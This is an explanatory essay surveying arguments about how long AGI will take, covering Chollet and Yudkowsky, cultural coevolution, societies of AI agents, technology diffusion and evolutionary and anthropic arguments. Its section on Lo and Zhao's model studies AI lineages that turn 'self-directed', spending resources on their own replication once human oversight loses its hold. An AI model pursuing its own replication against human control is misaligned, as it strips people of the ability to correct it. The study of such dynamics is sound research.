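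Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded to Chollet's essay almost paragraph by paragraph in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He aimed to show only that Chollet's arguments don't rule out an intelligence explosion, not that one will happen.

Chollet denies that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky answers that the real world contains only orderly problems, and that some methods handle far more of these than others. He compares two ways of predicting a biased coin. One always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. The other, Laplace's rule of succession, gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. This starts at one half and reaches 151/227, or about two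 thirds, after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the coin does land heads 73 per cent of the time, the first method predicts better at first, but Laplace's rule is nearly as accurate within a couple of hundred flips. Laplace's rule also works for a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, for which the first method predicts badly. A person is more general still, and would notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails.

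Children don't develop properly without human company, but Yudkowsky points out that sight doesn't develop properly without light either. Genes come to rely on whatever is always present, including light and other people. A child's brain needs culture to develop, but this doesn't show how much information culture supplies, or that an engineer couldn't supply it another way.

Chollet also argues that if brains mattered most, the cleverest people would have extraordinary power, and they don't. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all very much alike. He says the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't show that people could never reach the Moon.

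Their disagreement about experience bears most directly on timescales. Chollet argues that intelligence can grow only as a mind, its body and its environment change together. Yudkowsky accepts that a machine needs some experience, but sees no reason why gaining it should take three decades rather than three days. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days it was far better than any human player, although people had studied the game for many centuries.

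AlphaGo Zero did rediscover and surpass a whole branch of human culture, but Go is well suited to learning by computer. Its rules never change, a computer can play millions of games in a few days, and the program can always determine who won. Someone testing a new boot or a new drug has to wait to see how it works in the real world. AlphaGo Zero shows that machines can quickly rediscover the parts of culture that a computer can test.

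Yudkowsky's evidence that one mind can beat a civilisation is weaker. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands, who discussed their moves online under the guidance of four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this to show how badly people combine their thinking. But Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, so the game wasn't a test of raw intelligence against culture.

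Yudkowsky cites the exponential growth of the world economy against Chollet's claim that progress is linear. But he broadly agrees that science has not sped up lately, which he blames on badly run institutions. Economic output is also different from problem-solving ability, and growth of a few per cent a year is far from an explosion. Yudkowsky's stronger argument is a thought experiment in which AI researchers think a thousand times faster but can't run new experiments in physics or biology. Because they would still have to wait for their computers, he guesses that AI research might go 50 times faster, which would fit a century of research into two years.

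Chollet's essay describes future superhuman AIs as "developed collectively over centuries". This need not mean they are centuries away, because he counts mathematics, science and books as part of the process that will produce them, and people began that work long ago.

Chollet's later remarks suggest a much shorter wait. In 2024, according to *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing money and attention to large language models, which he considered a dead end. A delay of that length would hardly matter to someone who thought AGI was centuries away. In March 2026, he discussed whether AGI would arrive by 2030 on the podcast Lightcone (2026), whose summary says he thinks it may require a fundamentally different approach. By then his complaint was about how companies build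 AI and had little to do with how long civilisations take to develop.

### Machines that learn from one another

Other researchers share Chollet's view of intelligence but use it as a guide to building AI. In *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021), the computer scientist Manfred Eppe interviews Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who studies how robots and children learn. Oudeyer dislikes the term AGI and prefers to talk about human-like intelligence, because he thinks every intelligence suits a particular environment and no single scale ranks them all. Ants, for example, solve problems of extreme heat and chemistry that people are bad at.

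In his view, the human environment is unusual because other people keep changing it. Ants have a rich social life whose rules stay the same, whereas children have to learn new games, words and tools that earlier generations didn't have, and they invent more when they grow up. To count as intelligent among people, a machine would have to keep up with these changes. Oudeyer complains that few standard tests for learning agents involve social problems, and that AI researchers work on adult language while neglecting the social understanding that infants show before they can talk.

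His own research is on curiosity. He and his colleagues programmed agents to seek out activities in which their predictions or control were improving, so an agent stops pursuing what it has mastered or can't yet learn. When they gave such an agent an artificial vocal tract, it went through phases very similar to those of a baby learning to make speech sounds, although nobody had programmed the order of the phases.

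Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues want other agents to supply the challenges as well. They think AI's main bottleneck is shifting from absorbing data to producing new data. The double-slit experiment, for example, showed light behaving as a wave, a result that a system trained on everything people knew beforehand could not have predicted. Reinforcement learning lets an agent produce data by acting, but in a small, unchanging world the agent soon settles into a routine and stops seeing anything new.

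Adding a second learner changes this. A beginner that plays only against a grandmaster loses every game, so it can't tell which of its moves were better. If its chance of winning is one in a thousand, the result of a game carries about a hundredth of a bit of information, compared with a full bit for an even match. A beginner that plays against a copy of itself always has an even match. When one copy finds a winning trick, the other has to find an answer, which gives the first a new problem. The agents' own progress produces a series of lessons, each slightly harder than the last, which researchers call an autocurriculum. Cheetahs and their prey make each other faster in much the same way.

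This process eventually stops producing anything new. In a two-player game that one side must lose, skilled players end up with a small set of strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues therefore look to richer kinds of interaction. Crowding pushes agents to find resources that others have overlooked. Lasting relationships reward cooperation, but they also reward cheating, then detecting cheats, then avoiding detection. Groups can grow into larger units that divide up the work, as cells did when they formed bodies. Human institutions do something similar with laws, reputations and pay. Language lets people keep what they learn and build on it.

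The aim is what Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call compounding innovation, in which each solution creates the next problem worth solving. They said in 2024 that no multi-agent system had achieved it, and that each mechanism alone had brought only partial success. They think a system combining all the mechanisms would have a better chance. Imitation alone won't achieve it, for much the same reason as in Boyd's model. When inventing takes a lot of effort, copiers crowd out inventors. In a related problem, language models trained carelessly on their own output gradually lose the rarer kinds of material.

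This is a research proposal, and no finished system exists to test it. It does not imply a long wait, because software agents can play thousands of rounds in an hour. Biological arms races are slow because animals must breed between rounds.

### How the culture claim gets to centuries

None of these authors argues that AGI is centuries away. Levy thinks genuinely intelligent machines may arrive in the first half of this century, and the two groups who want to build social learning into AI give no dates. Boyd and colleagues, like Pinker, are explaining how people came to dominate the Earth. Their evidence supports the first step of the culture claim, that human-level intelligence depends on a large stock of culture. To conclude that AGI is centuries away, a defender must add that machines can't copy this stock and have to grow their own at something like the human pace.

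In the formula *fT/s*, *T* is now the age of the culture and *f* the share of it that machines must regrow. If we count from 50,000 years ago, machines working at human speed would need 5,000 years to regrow a tenth of the culture, but only 50 years if they could copy all but a thousandth of it.

The cases that show how hard culture is to invent also show how quickly newcomers can copy it. The Inuit worked out over generations how to live on King William Island, and Amundsen learned enough from them to survive two winters there. The Polar Inuit failed to reinvent the kayak in 40 years but adopted it at once when visitors brought one.

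However, Amundsen had teachers, and the Polar Inuit had kayaks in front of them. When they had only memories of kayaks, they couldn't build one. Levy notes that some culture may consist of bodily know-how that books can't convey, so a machine would need a suitable body to acquire it. This is a good reason to think that *f* is above zero for a system trained on text, but not to expect centuries, because a robot with good enough hands could learn from people, as apprentices do, and then pass the skill to every other robot of the same design.

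Machines would also have to develop any culture that people haven't yet produced. Levy thinks they could speed this up by simulating many variants of a culture and keeping the best. That would work where a simulation can show which variant is better. Kayak makers needed 50 years to perfect Reimer's keel partly because they had to build each version and take it out to sea, and a machine used to improve the keel further would still need to find out how a real kayak handles in real waves. But machines only have to do this to go beyond what people know. If AGI means matching the people alive today, the culture it needs already exists.

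## The case that people and machines must develop together

A defender of the long-timescale view can accept that machines may copy existing human culture and still argue that they will need people to develop it further. This joint-development claim has two parts. The partnership thesis is that general intelligence will belong to people and machines working together, never to machines alone. The pace thesis is that people will set the speed of development because they learn and reorganise more slowly than machines.

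The pace thesis doesn't follow from the partnership thesis. Suppose people and machines improve in rounds, and each round takes people time *h* and machines time *k*. After *n* rounds, *n*(*h* + *k*) has passed. Faster machines reduce only *k*, so the total can't fall below *nh*. Twenty rounds would take people about five months if they need a week to check each one, but about 500 years if each has to wait for a new generation to grow up. Someone who expects a long wait must therefore show that people's part is slow, that the work needs many rounds, and that machines can't take over what people do.

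### Lee on how software evolves

Lee has written software for 40 years, and for most of that time he thought of his programs as his own creations. He now calls this digital creationism, the belief that someone deliberately chose every feature of a technology. He compares it to taking credit for groceries because you drove to the supermarket. *Are We Losing Control?* borrows the French philosopher Alain's example of fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copied existing boats. Badly made ones sank after a voyage or two and nobody copied them, so in a sense the sea designed the boats. Lee thinks that software engineers similarly supply mutations, and that users and their culture select among them. He suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did.

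Even the mutations come only partly from the engineer. An engineer writes in a programming language that remained in use while competing languages fell out of use, builds on libraries of other people's code, and looks up answers on message boards. Lee believes these tools affect the finished program more than all the engineer's deliberate decisions.

On the website of his earlier book, Plato and the Nerd, Lee uses Wikipedia as an example of how both sides change: it makes its readers better informed, and they maintain and improve it. People also come to depend on software as much as it depends on them, which would become clear if computerised banking suddenly failed. Programs compete for human attention, and most fail to get it. Starting around 1995, Microsoft built Internet Explorer into every copy of Windows for free to eliminate competing browsers, and few kinds of browser survive today.

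The browser example is awkward for Lee, because one company's deliberate decision had a large effect on which browsers survived. He allows for this by calling the process "facilitated evolution", in which people breed software as farmers breed cattle, while also doing some top-down design. He accepts that an engineer decides everything a lift controller does, but he doubts that anyone designs a banking system or a smartphone that way. Deep learning mixes the two approaches, since engineers design a network's structure and its behaviour develops in training.

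Lee concludes that people have never controlled technology, so they aren't losing control of it now. At most, they can influence it slightly. His evidence is that privacy laws aimed at companies have done little, since users give up their privacy even when companies disclose in the small print what will happen to their data. This is weak support for the theory, because a badly drafted or badly enforced law would fail too.

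If Lee is right that people can't steer technology, the pace thesis becomes harder to defend, because they can't hold technology to a comfortable speed either. Lee himself expects coevolution to be fast. He says he means cultural change, not genetic change, and he compares the recent growth of software to the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animal appeared within about 20 million years. He also warns that rapid coevolution is dangerous to individuals because whole careers, such as taxi driving, may die out. This warning suggests he doesn't think technology can move only as fast as people adapt.

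He does accept a version of the partnership thesis. He would rather call AI "intelligence amplification", because a program whose output only a person can interpret resembles the neurons in a brain, which understand nothing by themselves. He shares the philosopher Daniel Dennett's hope that machines will go on depending on people, but he doesn't argue that they must. In a summary of his 2020 book for the website Rorotoko, he writes that software reproduces "mostly with our help, for now". He adds that, to the extent that human minds depend on human bodies, machines will never be like us, but that machines are acquiring bodies, such as self-driving cars. His account gives no reason to expect AGI in 2300 rather than 2030.

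### Why strong AI might have to be hybrid

Krinkin, Shichkina and Ignatyev come much closer to the full claim in *Co-evolutionary hybrid intelligence* (2021), where they write that strong AI "can only be hybrid", meaning that people must be part of it. They use "strong AI" to mean a system that can define its own tasks, create new algorithms, grasp meaning, identify causes, and work with people and other machines.

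Their argument begins with a test. A strong AI should solve some real problem that people's collective intelligence can't. How would anyone know that it had succeeded? They give three reasons why the answer must involve people:

1. Until someone solves the problem, people and machines each hold part of the relevant knowledge and of the ability to interpret it.
2. People have to help define the problem, want to solve it, and have some idea of how to judge a solution.
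3. If people lose the ability to do these things, nobody can establish that the machine has solved the problem, and the solution becomes meaningless.

Proponents of coevolution infer that human intelligence must develop in step with machine intelligence, and that machine intelligence must remain comprehensible to people. This would strongly support the claim that coevolution limits the pace of AI, since machine development would have to pause whenever human understanding fell behind.

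The first reason may describe how people and machines work together now, but it doesn't show that they must always work that way. The other two concern what people need to recognise a solution, and recognising one is usually much easier than finding it. In 2026, AI systems proved famous open conjectures that people had posed long before. People could check the proofs, although they hadn't been able to find them. Someone who sets a problem and checks the answer is a partner only in a weak sense, because they don't help find the solution.

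People also benefit from many things they don't understand. A drug can cure patients before anyone knows why it works, and doctors can judge it by its results. Krinkin and colleagues have a stronger case where results take decades to appear or where people disagree about what counts as success. They mention climate change and managing economies, where it might be reckless to follow a plan that nobody understands. That is a reason not to put an incomprehensible machine in charge, but it doesn't show that such a machine couldn't exist.

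The demand for comprehensibility is a statement about how AI *should* develop. Krinkin and colleagues complain that people can't explain neural networks' solutions, so engineers were already building machines that didn't meet that requirement. The demand would slow AI down only if developers followed it or governments enforced it.

The paper also states, without arguing for it, that people can't create anything that exceeds their own cognitive abilities. AlphaGo Zero's programmers could not have beaten it at Go, so the claim is false for at least one ability. It may still hold for intelligence as a whole, but the paper gives no reason to think that a broad set of abilities differs from a single one. Its other premise, that AI built mainly on data was approaching its limits in 2021, now looks wrong, because large language models trained on enormous amounts of text have gone far beyond the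 systems of that year.

Krinkin and colleagues say the speed of coevolution depends on three things: how well researchers can formally describe human thinking, how efficiently people and machines pass experience to each other, and how easily new products fit into the existing division of labour. They give no dates, but their medical example suggests that a round of coevolution could be fairly short. Researchers in St Petersburg built a device that measures involuntary movements of people's limbs. An AI system plots the signals and picks out characteristic fragments. Specialists link these fragments to stages of neurological disease and adjust the treatment, and their labels help retrain the system. In each round, the doctors learn some neurology and the system gets better data. A round that includes trying out a treatment might last months or years, but it doesn't require a new generation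 of doctors.

People's part could also slow down. The paper warns that people who hand over mental work to machines may lose some of their abilities, which by its argument would make them worse at judging solutions. Lee considers the same worry but sees no sign that people are getting stupider.

### Societies of agents and people

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) offer a version of the partnership thesis that doesn't require a long wait. Their essay *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, published by Google DeepMind's new institute, suggests that AGI may arrive through societies of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. Together, the agents would be more capable than any single model, and people would live and work in the same networks as them.

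The essay relies on an analogy with the major transitions in evolution, in which units that once reproduced separately combined into a larger unit. Single cells, for example, became the parts of animals and plants. When the units belong to different species, the process is called symbiogenesis. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group that explored symbiogenesis as a way of thinking about people and AI.

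*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) made the case at more length a few months before the essay, with which it shares two authors. It argues that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social group and not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let knowledge accumulate, and then writing, law and bureaucracy built it into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the whole economy, so the accounting system was, in a practical sense, more intelligent than the scribe. In the paper's account, language models continue this series because engineers train them on the record of human communication.

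The history is more complicated than this. Some biologists think diet explains the size of primate brains better than group size does. And the scribe could hardly have kept accounts without a brain that had already evolved to handle language.

The more direct evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Evans and colleagues report that two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a conversation between speakers with different points of view who question and check one another. By increasing the amount of this conversation, the researchers showed that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. It also becomes more common when trainers reward a model only for correct answers. This is good evidence that reasoning benefits from disagreement but poor evidence that it needs people, because a single model can produce every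 side of the conversation.

Evans and colleagues expect people and AI to form mixed groups, which they call centaurs. One person might direct many agents, or one AI might serve many people, and a person could belong to several groups in a day. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part of the work, and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could set up a smaller group. Evans and colleagues think eight billion people may eventually interact with trillions of agents.

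None of this has to be slow, because agents, unlike animals, don't have to wait to breed a new generation. Evans and colleagues say the intelligence explosion is, in a very real sense, "already here". The DeepMind Institute's introduction, signed by Manyika, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, begins with the words "As we near AGI". These writers accept the partnership thesis but reject the pace thesis, or at least see no need for it.

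Whether people would hold such a society back depends on how many of its roles need a person. *Agent networks* (Neely, 2026) reports the DeepMind essay as saying that performance isn't tied directly to who or what fills a role. Evans and colleagues similarly argue that courtrooms work because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever occupies them. If an AI can fill any role equally well, an organisation in a hurry can replace its slowest members, who will mostly be human. Evans and colleagues want people to stay so that no single concentration of intelligence regulates itself. That is a good political reason for including people, but it doesn't imply that the society would be less intelligent without them. Neely agrees that anyone could fill a role without affecting the quality of the work, but insists that a named person must answer for the whole system. How much this would slow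 the system down depends on how often that person had to approve something.

A society of agents may not be necessary. A Russian-language news report, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), describes work by five DeepMind researchers on what they call Patchwork AGI. They think a network of specialised agents, models and software tools could reach general intelligence, and might cost less than using one general model for everything. Such a network could consist almost entirely of machines. But the researchers accept that AGI could also come as a single model, and that there is no convincing evidence yet of a system with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence.

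### Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us to exist. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to work out when that would be true. Unlike Lee, they specify exactly what reproduces, what varies and what selects.

The AI population in the model consists of instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. Instances that share a heritable policy, such as the members of one model family, form a lineage. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year, so a human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations. An instance's offspring are the new instances its earnings pay for.

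In each cycle, an instance is either "aligned" and uses a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people, or "self-directed" and uses everything on its own replication. With probability *p*, a shock such as a failure of shared software hits the whole lineage at once, and its instances need repair. People repair an aligned instance with probability *a* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *a*, so *a* measures how accurately they reward help. The table gives the average number of offspring in the simplest version, where *m* is the number for a self-directed instance in a normal cycle, *H* is the number that human repair makes possible, and *S* is the number that the lineage can restore by itself.

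| Behaviour | Cycle with a shock (probability *p*) | Normal cycle (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | *aH* + *S* | *m*(1 − *c*) |
| Self-directed | (1 − *a*)*H* + *S* | *m* |

Suppose that people always repair the right instances (*a* = 1) and that AI can't repair itself (*S* = 0). If a share *x* of a lineage's instances is aligned, its average growth rate per cycle is

*p* log(*xH*) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *cx*)).

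The logarithms are there because growth compounds. A lineage that doubles in every normal cycle and then loses everything in one shock ends up with nothing, however high its average growth. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives *x* = *p*/*c*, or full alignment if *p* is larger than *c*. If shocks come in 5 per cent of cycles and helping uses 10 per cent of an instance's resources, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is half aligned.

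The paper's main result is that helping people can survive natural selection because it works as insurance. A lineage that helps people gives up some growth in normal cycles but gets repaired after a shock. This doesn't require any instance to care about people or plan ahead.

The insurance can easily lose its value. If people repair instances at random, selection favours no alignment at all. The same happens once an AI lineage can repair itself well enough. With shocks in 2 per cent of cycles and a cost of 10 per cent, about a fifth of the human repair capacity is enough, even if people choose perfectly which instances to repair. A growing AI population can also spread a fixed amount of human help too thinly. And people may stop choosing carefully, because those who don't bother still get much of the benefit. Even when some alignment survives, it may be too little to keep the human population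 from declining.

In one set of 1,000 simulations, AI could repair itself, and how much people helped it depended on how many people there were. All the runs began from the same position and differed only in when shocks occurred. In 52 per cent of them, alignment rose high enough within ten human generations to secure lasting human growth. Lo and Zhao therefore treat partnership as something that can end, whereas the partnership thesis holds only if it is permanent.

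Some changes in the model take centuries, because the favoured lineage wins only by outgrowing the others and its advantage may be small. If it starts with a fraction *z* of a rival's numbers and its growth rate is higher by *d* per cycle, it needs on average at least log(1/*z*)/*d* cycles to catch up. In the example above, the half-aligned lineage outgrows a fully aligned one by only about 1.7 per cent per cycle, and a three-quarters aligned one by about 0.5 per cent. If the rival starts with a thousand times its numbers, catching up takes on average at least 410 cycles in the first case and 1,360 in the second. At 50 cycles per human generation, that is at least 8 and 27 generations.

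Lo and Zhao simulated a mostly aligned population of AI systems after people stop controlling which ones can replicate. The population takes a median of between 600 and 2,200 cycles to get close to the aligned share that selection now favours. That is 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years at 25 years per generation. The change is much faster when aligned systems are at a larger disadvantage. If people stop rewarding help altogether and helping still reduces replication by 5 per cent per cycle, then after 50 cycles a fully aligned lineage has only about 8 per cent of its former size relative to a self-directed one.

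These centuries give the long-timescale view little support. They come from small differences in growth and the rarity of the favoured lineage, and would appear even if people responded instantly. They are the time it takes for the mix of helpful and self-directed behaviour to change. The model doesn't measure intelligence, so it can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. It also assumes that this mix changes through selection among existing lineages, while a developer who wanted a more helpful AI could try to train one in the next cycle. Lo and Zhao say that their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the quantities in the model are hard to estimate.

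### Why technologies spread at human speed

The history of technology gives the pace thesis better support. Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, happens only as fast as people and institutions can adapt. Companies have to turn an AI model into useful products, workers have to learn to use them, organisations have to rearrange their work, and people have to settle the laws and norms. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 per cent, and it was remarkable because it lasted so long.

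The switch to electricity shows why people can take so long to adapt to a new technology. Many factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big improvements came when they rebuilt their factories around a separate small motor for each machine. This required new buildings and new ways of organising the work, so better motors alone would not have removed the delay.

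Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the effects of AI, and they don't claim that its capabilities can advance only after diffusion. They imagine a much more competent version of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that could search the web and use other tools while it reasoned. They say that building it would take better engineering and more training but no scientific breakthrough, and that it would arguably count as AGI under some existing definitions. They still expect it to fail at many real-world tasks, partly because it couldn't learn new skills from experience without further training.

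They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and its use soon helped to end a war. They expect that AGI will not arrive at such an obvious moment or affect the economy immediately. On this view, a company could build AGI within a few years and the economy could still take decades to change. Brooks's forecast doesn't separate invention from adoption, because he dates AGI by how long driverless cars will take to spread, and a car may be able to drive itself long before most cars do.

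Diffusion could still delay AGI itself under some definitions. If AGI means outperforming people at most economically valuable work, developers may have to put a system into many workplaces to find out whether it qualifies. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the work it has to match will change, because people will shift to tasks that nobody has automated yet. Some skills may also leave no record outside the workplace, so developers couldn't collect data on them until organisations had adopted an earlier, less capable system. A hospital that takes ten years to allow AI on its wards would delay any training that depends on data from them. This kind of delay affects AI research much less, because developers can use a new model in their own work as soon as they have trained it, though people may slow that research in other ways.

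## The case that engineers need not repeat the history

The arguments for a long timescale all assume that machines must repeat some slow process from natural or human history. Hans Moravec and David Chalmers looked at the same history and concluded that engineers could do it much faster.

Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, observed that vertebrates and molluscs evolved intelligence separately, from an ancestor with only a primitive net of nerve cells. He inferred that if something has evolved, designing an equally good version can't be impossibly difficult. Birds, bats and insects had likewise shown that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in steps:

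1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, by mechanical and non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution did this, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people will produce human-level AI before long, unless something stops them.

A disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban, for example, might stop them. The argument depends mostly on step 2, which relies on engineers having the foresight that evolution lacked. But Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, so someone who holds a mild form of the long-timescale view, and expects AGI in two or three hundred years, could accept the whole argument.

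### Which premises need outside support

Shulman and Bostrom break the argument into smaller steps, which makes its gaps easier to see.

| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Evolution produced human intelligence. | Biology, beyond serious doubt |
| If so, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce. | Needs a theory of what we can infer from our own existence |
| If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Needs evidence about engineers, from outside evolutionary history |
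| If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long. | Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant it |

The third premise is less obvious than it looks. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution's success as an upper limit on a problem's difficulty, provided that intelligent search is faster than selection. Engineers have produced some things that evolution never did, such as supersonic flight and nuclear fission. But a bacterium can build a copy of itself from simple nutrients in under an hour, and no engineer has made a machine that does anything like it from raw materials. So we can't infer how soon engineers will match something from the fact that it evolved.

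Shulman and Bostrom add that anyone confident enough in AI researchers to accept this premise without evidence hardly needs the argument from evolution. They also consider having engineers rerun natural selection on computers, but they estimate that the computing power required is far out of reach unless the process can be made much more efficient.

### Why design can be faster than selection

Natural selection favours intelligence only where it leads to more offspring, so a cleverer animal that takes longer to mature may be selected against. Where most animals die early, an ability to learn has little time to be useful. Engineers can reward intelligence directly, and can arrange their tests from easy to hard so that each small improvement can be rewarded.

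Mutations also arise whether or not they are likely to help. Animals keep producing mutations that have always been lethal, and selection can't use the results of one mutation to predict what a similar one will do. The program that trains a neural network, by contrast, calculates which way to move every weight. In a network with *N* weights, a small step in a random direction typically changes the penalty by only about 1/√*N* as much as a step of the same size in the best direction, and half the time it increases the penalty. With a billion weights, that is about one part in 30,000. Calculating the best direction takes only a few times as much computing as running the network. This advantage is limited to adjusting the weights, because people still choose a network's structure and training method largely by trial and error.

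Engineers can also combine inventions more freely than evolution can. A useful gene in octopuses can't spread to crows, but a programmer who finds a better training method can use it in a completely different system. Once a system is trained, engineers can copy it as often as needed.

Finally, engineers don't need to repeat the evolution of the molecules that supply cells with energy or the contest between immune systems and parasites, which have probably accounted for a lot of natural selection.

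These are good reasons to think that *s* in the formula *fT/s* is well above 1, but they don't give its value. Shulman and Bostrom expect the savings to be large but find no basis for even a rough estimate.

### Pope's comparison of brains and genes

The AI researcher Quintin Pope has made a related estimate of how much faster culture changes than genes. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Each brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while selection updates the species' genes once. Most animals lose nearly all that learning at death. If people pass on even one part in 10,000 of theirs, about 120,000 updates survive, so culture changes roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

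This comparison treats one generation of selection as equal to one brain update. Pope thinks that favors selection, because a brain probably learns more from each update. But a generation of selection tests thousands of gene variants across a whole population, so it might be worth a great many brain updates. If one generation is worth *v* updates, culture is only 120,000/*v* times faster.

In a simple model by the physicist David MacKay, a species that reproduces sexually can gain at most about as many bits of information per generation as the square root of its genome's size. For the three billion letters of the human genome, that is about 55,000 bits. If a brain update is worth one bit, *v* could be as high as 55,000, and culture would be only about twice as fast as genes. Real populations probably gain far less. Dairying, for example, could spread about a thousand times faster than the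 gene variant for digesting milk. So culture is very likely much faster than genes, but the figure of 100,000 depends heavily on guesses.

Pope thinks forecasters should stop using evolution as a guide to AI's pace, and doesn't use the comparison to predict rapid progress. Pope attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to culture, which let people keep what earlier generations had learned. AI developers don't throw away nearly all of a system's learning at each step, so Pope thinks they have no comparable gain to make. This also counts against the evolution claim. Engineering is part of culture and moves at culture's speed, so we can infer little from the slowness of genes about how long engineers will take.

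### What our own existence can tell us

The second premise in the table, that intelligence is non-hard for evolution, faces a more serious objection. Shulman explains it by comparing intelligence with sonar. If sonar almost never evolved, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so the existence of bats and dolphins is evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve. We can't reason the same way about intelligence, because however rarely it evolves, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

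Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme possibilities. In one, human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In the other, it takes so much luck that only one in 10^1000 of those planets ever produces it. In either case, every civilisation would find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet. If the second possibility were true, engineers who reran evolution on a computer might have to simulate an enormous number of planets to get one success.

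Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of these people, and you know all this. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

The self-sampling assumption says that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence for theories on which more observers exist. They give different answers:

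| | Before you learn your room number | After you learn that it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | Heads and tails are equally likely | Heads is 100 times as likely |
| Self-sampling plus self-indication | Tails is 100 times as likely | Heads and tails are equally likely |

If you accept only self-sampling, a low room number is evidence for heads, because everyone would have a low number after heads but only one person in a hundred would after tails. If you also accept self-indication, you start by favouring tails because it creates a hundred times as many people, and the evidence from the room number then cancels out that initial preference.

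If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, then under self-sampling our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, because every member of the class comes from a planet where it evolved. Self-indication overwhelmingly favours easy evolution, because there would be about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us if intelligence evolved easily. Even if all other evidence made the hard case a trillion trillion times as likely as the easy one, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard case is false.

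Many people find it absurd that someone could settle a question in biology this way without studying any biology. Another odd result of self-indication is that if you give any chance at all to the idea that infinitely many observers like you exist, you have to become certain of it.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reach a much more modest conclusion. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of picking you out of all the observers there are. The first grows with the number of observers and the second shrinks with it, so the two effects cancel. What remains is proportional to the probability that the universe contains any observers at all:

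1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*,

where *N* is the number of places where life could arise and *p* is the chance that observers evolve at any one of them. With a million such places, our existence fits a *p* of one in a thousand as well as a *p* of one half. It counts strongly only against values far below one in a million, at which there would probably be nobody anywhere. The universe may contain vastly more than a million suitable places, so intelligence could be extremely rare without making our existence surprising.

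*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire, 2025) rejects the selection effect in the related case of the origin of life. The usual argument is that, given that we are here, the probability that Earth has life is 1 whether or not life starts easily, so finding life here is no evidence either way. Whitmire objects that this judges the evidence after the fact. As *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises his view, we should ask how likely life was to arise on Earth when it was still just another lifeless planet of its type. Life on Earth is then good evidence that life starts easily. But the same reasoning applied to intelligence favours the easy case about as strongly as self-indication does, so anyone who finds self-indication's result absurd should doubt Whitmire's reasoning too.

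### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Other animals provide evidence that is less subject to the selection effect, because observers had to find intelligence among their own ancestors but not in octopuses.

Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster sealed in a fishbowl, probes the bowl for a long time, and finally pulls out the cork. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from our line about 100 million years ago, and Moravec reports that some stuffed the bells around their necks with mud before stealing bananas at night.

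Separate lineages can develop similar abilities, which biologists call convergent evolution. This suggests that selection could get from very simple nervous systems to learning, memory and tool use without extraordinary luck. That helps the case for AI, because much of what engineers need to understand about brains probably evolved after the first nervous systems.

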